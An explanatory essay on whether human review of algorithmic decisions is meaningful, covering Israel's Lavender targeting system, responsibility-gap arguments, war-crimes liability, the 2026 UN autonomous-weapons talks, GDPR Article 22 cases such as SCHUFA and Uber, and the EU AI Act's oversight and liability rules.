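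The IDF says in an explanation of its data technologies that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and an operational commander then decides whether to attack. Space War, a military news site, quotes spokesman Nadav Shoshani as saying that the database exists "to aid human analysis, not to replace it".

The IDF and the officers contradict each other about whether Lavender rated people. They may both be partly right about human review, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what happened under pressure. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

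The officers say that in the early weeks nobody had to study the evidence behind Lavender's names before the final twenty-second approval. Such a quick approval would be less alarming if a colleague had already spent an hour on the evidence. A field commander's later approval would add little protection if the commander relied on the same unchecked identification. The IDF could help settle the dispute by releasing the time analysts spent on each name and the share they rejected, but it gave neither figure in its reply to the Guardian.

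### A list of exam students

In February 2025, an Associated Press investigation by Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke raised new questions about human review of Israel's AI-assisted targeting. An intelligence officer told the reporters that a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic was attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list of at least 1,000 school students, but the system had treated them as possible militants. The officer said the files contained no other incriminating evidence.

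The officer also described a machine translation that confused two meanings of an Arabic word, a payment and part of a grenade launcher. The first person to check the translation missed the error, which could have put people on a target list for discussing payments. The officer caught both mistakes but worried that young colleagues under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions. The military told the Associated Press that analysts independently examine targets with senior officers.

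This is one unnamed person's account, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. It still shows that review can save lives if the reviewer opens the file and understands the language. A 20-second check that the target is male would have missed both errors. Like the child-protection workers in Allegheny County, this officer could check the system's output against another source.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

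If Lavender picks the wrong man and an officer approves him as a target, it may be unclear who deserves the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a general form of this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such behaviour to be fairly held responsible for it, even when it causes harm.

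Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow considers who could answer for it:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they cannot predict what it will do after it learns from experience.
- The commander chose to send the weapon, but the more it really makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the commander for them.
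- The weapon itself cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for deaths like these. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

The step about the commander is the easiest to doubt. An officer who releases a dangerous animal into a crowd cannot predict whom it will bite, but is clearly to blame for the bites. Sparrow would reply that commanders can accept responsibility for a known risk, but that it is unfair to blame them for decisions that were truly the weapon's own. How much this reply matters depends on how unpredictable the weapon is.

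An officer who approves AI-generated targets without the knowledge and control to make a real decision risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's errors. Lavender could not launch a strike, and a person reportedly approved every name, so a human appears to be responsible for each target.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it precisely. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Both conditions apply to the whole system, including the people in it, so adding a person who presses a button does not automatically satisfy them.

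The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the relevant facts. A simple test is to change a fact that ought to matter and ask whether the decision would change too. In war, a person's role matters a great deal, because soldiers may generally attack a fighter but not a civilian.

Suppose Lavender flags a baker because he uses a phone that once belonged to a militant. The strike should not go ahead, but the officer checks only whether the target is male and so would make the same decision for the baker as for the militant. The officer would reject the target if the phone's new owner were a woman. The 20-second approval fails the tracking condition because it responds to one relevant fact but not to most of the others.

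The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The approving officer satisfies only part of this condition. They knew that approval could lead to a bombing and that about one name in ten was wrong, but had no way to tell which ones. The commanders who adopted the lists reportedly had the results of the sample, and they could change the cutoff or demand a proper check. If the officers' account is accurate, the decision to use Lavender in this way is much easier to trace to those commanders than to the officer who spent 20 seconds on a name.

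A system can therefore pass the tracing condition while failing the tracking condition. Someone is then answerable for a badly controlled system, which is different from a responsibility gap. The review process the IDF describes would satisfy both conditions if analysts followed it in practice. An analyst who independently examines the evidence can respond to the fact that a man is a baker, and would know enough to answer for the decision.

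The conditions do not specify how much understanding is enough. Most soldiers do not understand how a missile's guidance works, yet we hold them responsible for firing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that soldiers need to know when the missile is likely to miss, not how its circuits work. By that standard, an officer who uses Lavender should know what kinds of people it tends to misidentify.

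### Does the gap exist, and would it matter?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. That argument assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes wrongful harm. Himmelreich argues that they can have enough control simply by being in command, because they decide whether to deploy the weapon. A commander can therefore be responsible for what follows without choosing each target.

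Himmelreich's reply fits Lavender well. Nobody could know in advance that the system would pick a particular baker, but commanders could expect it to pick many people wrongly because their own staff had measured its error rate. They reportedly chose to use the list anyway. The reply is less convincing for a system whose failures nobody could reasonably have expected, though a commander may still deserve blame for deploying it without enough testing.

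In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why they would be so bad. One worry is that people will act carelessly if nobody is answerable for the results. Königs does not think that either this worry or the rules of just war makes gaps a serious problem. For example, a state can regulate a dangerous technology or compensate its victims without first finding someone who deserves blame.

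It is unclear whether states would do so. An army under pressure may have little reason to slow down if neither its officers nor its commanders expect to be held accountable for mistakes. But this is a reason for better rules and incentives, which states could create even if philosophers never agreed on who deserves the blame.

John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps can be welcome. Sometimes every option wrongs someone, as when two patients need the only ventilator. Whoever decides may carry guilt and blame for years, even if they were not at fault. Leaving some of these choices to a machine could spare people that burden. Danaher does not claim that every gap is good, since delegation also has drawbacks.

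Danaher's argument gives little support for using Lavender as the officers describe. Whether a man is a militant or a baker is mostly a question of fact, and the officers could often have answered it by examining the evidence for longer. The decision was not tragic in Danaher's sense, because the army could have checked more carefully. Doing so might have meant striking fewer militants, which defenders of speed would consider a serious drawback, but commanders should have to answer for that trade-off.

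### When an approval can be a crime

The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy fighters but not civilians. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also call off the attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A state that breaks these rules may owe compensation, but convicting an individual is harder because prosecutors must also prove what that person knew and intended.

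The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. Israel has not joined the treaty and disputes the court's jurisdiction over Gaza, but the statute is a useful guide to the rules. In each row of the table, an officer approves a strike on one man. The man is in fact a civilian in the first three rows and a fighter in the last.

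| What the officer believed | Probable result for the officer |
|---|---|
| He was a fighter, after a careful check | No war crime, because it was an honest mistake |
| He was a fighter, after a 20-second check | Probably no war crime at the ICC, because carelessness is not intent |
| He was a civilian | War crime of intentionally attacking a civilian |
| He was a fighter, but the strike would kill clearly too many civilians | War crime of launching a disproportionate attack |

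The officer in the second row may still have acted unlawfully. The strike could breach the duty to verify targets, and a military court might punish the officer for neglecting that duty. The last row shows that a strike can be a crime even if Lavender identified the target correctly. The reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths is therefore a separate legal issue from the 10% error rate.

Knowing the error rate makes the second row harder. If one name in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, an officer who approves 20 names has an 88% chance of approving at least one wrongly:

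1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If each target is 90% likely to be a militant, the chance that a list of 100 names includes at least one civilian is almost 100%. A prosecutor could argue that an officer who approved the whole list knew that civilians would die. The defence would answer that the officer meant to attack militants and thought that each target was 90% likely to be one. The ICC asks whether the accused knew that a result would occur "in the ordinary course of events", which is much closer to certainty than to a 10% risk. It is unclear whether a court would consider each approval separately or all of them together.

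Other courts may require less for a conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* that recklessly attacking civilians could be enough. Under that standard, an officer who knew the list was unreliable and chose not to check it would be at greater risk of conviction. Obeying orders would not necessarily protect the officer, because the Rome Statute allows that defence to war crimes only in narrow circumstances, and never if the order was manifestly unlawful.

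A commander can be guilty in two main ways. The first is direct, by ordering a crime or knowingly contributing to it. The second is command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that:

- people under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
- the commander knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances;
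- the commander did not take the necessary and reasonable steps to stop it or have it investigated; and
- the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those people properly.

It is easier to prove that a commander "should have known" about a crime than that an officer intended one, because a commander who ignores obvious warnings meets that standard. But the commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime, which creates a problem for cases like Lavender. If every officer honestly believed that each target was a militant, none of them may have committed one.

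A commander could therefore make prosecution harder by giving officers too little time to learn that a target was a civilian. Prosecutors could still try to prove that the commander personally intended unlawful attacks, perhaps by showing that the commander knew the lists were unreliable and removed the checks anyway. That would be difficult without clear evidence of intent. A court might be unable to convict such a commander even if Himmelreich is right that the commander deserves the blame.

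### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At the latest conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the treaty's 128 member states asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). States will decide later whether the instrument will be legally binding.

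About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

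Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the text on the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions".

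The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the agreement as a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Countries that want a treaty gained a two-year timetable for drafting a text, but they have no guarantee of what it will prohibit, and any member can block binding rules again at the end.

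States also left open how much control a person must have over an attack, which matters most for officers who approve targets. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Lavender would not meet that definition, because people approved the names and carried out the strikes. If the new rules used the same definition, an army could avoid them by having an officer approve each target, even if each review took only 20 seconds. The experts could prevent this by also setting conditions for approval, such as access to the underlying intelligence and enough time to examine it.

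Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, though the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it.

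## European law on when human review counts and who answers for it

Like the UN's definition of autonomous weapons, European data protection law can encourage nominal human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company may try to avoid this restriction by adding a person to the process.

### Article 22 and the incentive to add a reviewer

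Article 22 of the GDPR applies when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An insurer that sets prices automatically could do this by running a phone line where customers can ask a human to reconsider, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an older article reposted that year.

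None of these restrictions applies if a person really makes the decision. Suppose software rejects one borrower automatically, and a clerk rejects another after glancing at the same software's recommendation. If the clerk's rejection counts as a human decision, the second borrower has fewer rights than the first, although the clerk added nothing.

The same paper predicted that Article 22 would rarely matter in practice, because most systems supplement human judgement and an earlier version of the rule had been a "dead letter". That now looks too pessimistic. In 2023, two courts interpreted Article 22 in ways that make it harder to avoid, and in 2026 a regulator used it to fine Uber almost €825 million.

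European data protection authorities had already tried to close the gap with guidance in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the guidance requires human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But guidance does not bind courts, so its practical effect depends on whether judges adopt it.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a new British law that generally permits solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards, but still restricts those that use sensitive data such as health records. The law treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and a minister can define what that means. Critics think this test is ambiguous and encourages token review, though its wording is clearer than the GDPR's. A British company also gains less by pretending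 that a person made a decision, because it could often have automated the decision lawfully.

### A credit score can be a decision

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered the reach of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

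If that were the whole answer, she might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

The CJEU applied three conditions: there had to be a decision, software alone had to make it, and it had to affect the person significantly. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. A German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores, so the effect was significant. Creating the score was therefore an automated decision, at least when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee who reviewed the application afterwards could not change that, because the automated decision had already been made.

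As a result, SCHUFA could create such scores only under one of Article 22's exceptions. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected does not object.

It is less clear how much influence counts as "strongly", and the judgment gives no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the outcome depended on the factual finding about how banks behaved. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 people with low scores would probably be covered, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60 would be.

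Refusal rates can also mislead. A bank may refuse those 97 people because their files show unpaid debts, and would have refused them without the score. Better evidence would come from comparing applicants with similar files but different scores. If the bank's answer changes with the score, its staff are relying on the score.

The judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another. It does not directly settle cases where a company builds its own system and has its staff approve the results, though the CJEU's concern about evasion seems just as relevant there.

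### The dismissed Uber drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that situation in April 2023, in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber said that its software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal rules required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. A lower court had accepted this description. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court found "meaningful human intervention" because both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

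WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber failed to show the appeal court that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a fraud alert and used the conversation to decide. It held that three of the four dismissals were solely automated and broke Article 22. The fourth driver had attended an interview before being dismissed, which made real human involvement plausible.

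An interview is reasonable evidence because it can give a reviewer information that the software lacks. But it does not show that the reviewer was willing to change the result, and a reviewer who skips it may still have studied the driver's trip records carefully. The ruling is more useful for requiring Uber to support its claim about human involvement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that outsiders find it almost impossible to prove that a human really made a decision. A driver in London could hardly show what two employees in Kraków had read, but Uber could have kept records of it.

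Uber and Ola also had to tell the drivers which factors their systems considered and roughly how much weight each received. Fountain Court (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding this information. The CJEU has since set a similar standard. According to *Unequal Uncertainty*, it requires an explanation complete and case-specific enough for the person to check whether the decision was accurate.

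However, the Amsterdam court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that limit because software can crucially influence a decision that a person formally makes. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered an explanation in a case that was not fully automated. The Amsterdam rule gives companies a second reason to add a reviewer, because they may not have to explain their software if they convince a court that people made the decisions. The final AI Act partly fills the gap by giving people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to help make a significant decision about them.

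Uber did not fully comply with the April ruling, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 1,400 times the €584,000. That fine concerned account closures and suspensions over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French authority that helped with the investigation. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all in those decisions, so it did not have to judge the quality of any review.

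*Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a blog post by the company Kaamel, reports that Uber considers the fine grossly disproportionate. Uber argues that it has dropped the policies, that they affected few drivers, and that its current process includes human review and appeals. The fine still changes the calculation for other companies, because €825 million would pay for 16,500 years of reviewers' work if a reviewer costs €50,000 a year.

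### Four tests of real review

The guidance, the Uber ruling and the AI Act suggest three tests of whether a reviewer's involvement is real: authority, competence and information. The EDPS adds a fourth, time, in a briefing on human oversight that it presents as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

| Test | What the reviewer needs | What an organisation could show |
|---|---|---|
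| Authority | Power to change the result without being punished for it | Past overrides and how managers responded |
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject and of the system's weaknesses | Training records and results on test cases |
| Information | Evidence beyond the system's output | Files opened and people contacted |
| Time | Long enough to use that evidence | Cases per reviewer per hour |

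No fixed number of minutes would suit every decision. The EDPS points out that checking whether a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law.

A regulator also can't reliably judge human review by counting overrides alone. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time, which the EDPS considers a reason to question whether officers were using independent judgement. But if a tool is right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer would also agree with it 95% of the time.

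Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be harmful. Suppose a system is right in 97 of 100 cases and a company tells its staff to override ten of its decisions to prove their independence. The staff can correct at most three errors, so at least seven of the overrides will be wrong, and accuracy will fall to 93% or lower. A low override rate justifies a closer look at the cases, but it is not enough to show that review was nominal.

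### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The GDPR regulates how an organisation makes a particular decision, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI system and the organisation that uses it. The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring, deciding on public benefits and many kinds of medical device.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

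- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output; and
- stop the system safely.

Laws rarely name a psychological tendency, and automation bias is a sensible one to choose. But Article 14 only requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it, which is weak protection. The students in Skitka's flight simulator who had these errors explained to them still obeyed more than 40% of the wrong prompts.

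A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule if applying it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, the fields where a wrong match can do the most harm.

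The value of the second check depends heavily on whether it is done "separately". Suppose the software produces 100 false matches, and each checker would wrongly confirm 20% of them. If their errors are independent, only four false matches will pass both checks. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and agrees with it 80% of the time, 16 will pass, so the second checker will have caught only four of the 20 that the first let through. Requiring two independent confirmations also means missing more true matches. If each checker recognises 90% of them, the two together will confirm only 81%.

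Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Including an override button is part of the provider's job, but the provider cannot stop an employer from punishing staff who use it.

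| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Provider |
| Explain its limits and the oversight it needs | Provider |
| Choose, train and support suitable overseers | Deployer |
| Monitor the system and respond to serious risks | Deployer |
| Tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them | Deployer |

The individual overseer owes none of these duties personally. Providers and deployers that breach them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for a large company the higher figure is the limit. A radiologist employed by a hospital is neither a provider nor a deployer, so regulators cannot fine them under the Act for missing an error. However, a self-employed doctor who uses a high-risk system professionally is a deployer and could be fined. Employees can still face disciplinary action or prosecution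 under national law.

Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee that a decision counts as human under the GDPR. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that Articles 14 and 26 concern the choices of providers and deployers, not what happened in a particular case. If a bank buys a well-designed system and trains its staff properly, but a clerk approves every refusal without reading it, the refusals could still be automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

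In 2026 the EU also postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Until the duties apply, people who challenge a nominal review will mostly have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

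### Who pays when someone is harmed

The state receives the fines, so an injured person needs a separate claim for compensation. Suppose the staff radiologist from the earlier example, who carelessly confirms an AI system's wrong "clear" result, works at a European hospital.

The patient's most obvious claim is against the hospital, for the radiologist's negligence or for its own. National law governs both, so the details vary by country. The AI Act does not create a right to compensation, though a breach of Article 26 could help the patient prove that the hospital was careless.

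Under the GDPR, someone who suffers harm, including distress, from an unlawful automated decision can claim compensation from the organisation responsible for the data. This would help a dismissed driver more than the hospital patient, whose injury came from a misread scan rather than a breach of data protection law.

The radiologist will often pay nothing. In France, employees who act within the limits of their job are generally not personally liable to the victim. In Germany, the victim can sue the employee, but employment law makes the employer cover all of the cost for slight negligence and usually part of it for ordinary negligence. An employee who was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately may have to pay most or all of it. These rules suit human review fairly well, because an employer who sets a pace of 400 cases a day cannot easily pass the cost of the resulting mistakes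 to the reviewer who had to keep up.

The patient may also have a claim against the producer. A new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient must prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A substantial later change to an older system, including one made through an update, can bring it under the new directive.

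Proving a defect in a complex AI system could be very hard, so the directive lets courts order producers to disclose relevant evidence. Courts can also presume a defect in some circumstances, for example if the producer refuses to disclose that evidence or the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once Article 14 applies, a provider that gave doctors no practical way to reject a result might therefore find it harder to defend a claim.

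A producer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a reviewer should have caught the error. If a defect and the radiologist's carelessness together cause €100,000 of harm, the patient can claim the full amount from the producer, which can then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. American developers have been able to cite a doctor's power to override their software as part of their defence, but in Europe that argument will mostly affect how companies and hospitals split the compensation.

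The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data that is never used for work. It does not cover people whose only loss is a job offer or a loan. Most victims of biased or inconsistent review in hiring and lending will therefore have to rely on discrimination law, the GDPR or other national rules.

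A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI. According to Metikoš, it would have required disclosure of evidence when a high-risk system had harmed someone. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

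The withdrawal matters less for human review than it might seem, because the proposal's preamble excluded harm that followed from a human assessment where the AI had only given information or advice, on the grounds that such harm could be traced to a person. The drafters apparently assumed that adding a reviewer makes it clear who was at fault. But in the hospital example, the patient would still need to find out whether the radiologist had enough time and what the hospital knew about the system's errors.

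### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All these rules assume that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined that assumption in 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world, and found three approaches to human oversight.

| Approach | Policies | Example | Green's main objection |
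|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token reviewer may be enough to avoid the rule |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Allegheny County's documents on its screening tool | People usually override algorithms badly |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines the term precisely, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

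His first criticism is that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Explanations do not reliably help and can make people trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

The second criticism is that the promise of human review makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts blame to the people who operate them. Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries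 about its accuracy and fairness remain.

Blame also shifted to individual officers in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers would have to reject 96 of every 100 matches to avoid suspecting an innocent person. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief more responsible for choosing to use the system and the software companies more responsible for choosing to sell it.

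The first criticism now looks too sweeping. Green already acknowledged that Allegheny's staff had caught many of their tool's errors. Since 2022, a randomised trial in Colorado has found fewer injuries among children when child-protection teams could see a risk score, and research has shown that recruiters at Jobindex make an AI's candidate lists more balanced. The second criticism still holds, because a government can use its reviewers to avoid asking whether the system is good enough. Even excellent reviewers could not justify a system whose purpose is wrong, such as some forms of mass surveillance.

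### Approval by institutions

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a system before using it. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide without human reviewers.

In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether the decision is suitable for an algorithm. A decision that mainly requires a prediction may be suitable if the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. One that requires weighing conflicting goals in each person's circumstances should stay mainly with people. If the agency plans to combine human judgment with an algorithm, it would also have to show that the combination works, by testing it on ordinary people in a laboratory and then on the professionals who would use it. It would adopt the system only if it improved the professionals' decisions. Afterwards, it would keep monitoring the professionals, for example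 by checking whether they override the system more often for one racial group.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Green models this on a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This would give the main decision to people who, unlike a clerk, have the power to reject or improve the system. But professionals who know they are in an experiment may be more careful than they would be after a year of routine cases. A busy council may also approve a technical report without understanding it, in which case its own review could become nominal. The proposal fits public agencies better than private banks or employers, because elected bodies do not normally approve private credit and hiring systems.

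The AI Act takes a small step in the same direction. Public bodies and some private companies, including many lenders, must assess how certain high-risk systems will affect people's rights and describe how human oversight will work before first using them. They do not have to prove that their overseers can catch errors, which is the evidence Green considers most important.

### Can better conditions make individual review work?

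Sterz and colleagues' answer is more hopeful because an organisation can act on each of its four requirements: means, knowledge, self-control and intentions. The EDPS adopts a version that replaces self-control with agency, meaning the freedom to override the system when appropriate.

An employer can do a lot to shape its staff's intentions. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt programme used automated data matching to demand repayments from welfare recipients. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debts, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices they issued. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, some reviewers put the company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests a similar problem.

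The EDPS recommends that training include real examples of the system's failures. It also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, and that outside auditors examine how reviewers behave. For important decisions, it suggests that a second person check the first reviewer's work or judge the case independently.

A bank could test whether human review of loan recommendations works by using a method from airport security. Screening software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught the threat. Suppose the bank plants 50 wrong recommendations and 50 right ones among a reviewer's cases over a year, using invented applicants so that nobody is harmed. A reviewer who overrides 40 of the wrong ones and five of the right ones is clearly helping. One who overrides ten of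 each is not, even though 20 overrides might look like evidence of independent judgment.

Planted cases would have helped Uber, which could not show that its risk team's work was more than symbolic. They would also provide some of the evidence that Green wants from agencies. Both Green and the EDPS reject using reviewers to excuse a defective system or to take the blame when it fails. Their main difference is that Green wants agencies to prove, before they adopt a system, that people can oversee it, while the EDPS treats oversight as one safeguard among several, which organisations should keep testing and improving.

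Article 14 permits either approach. It requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", but does not require providers to measure how many errors overseers catch or how many correct results they reject. The technical standards for complying with the Act could require both figures before the duties take effect in December 2027.
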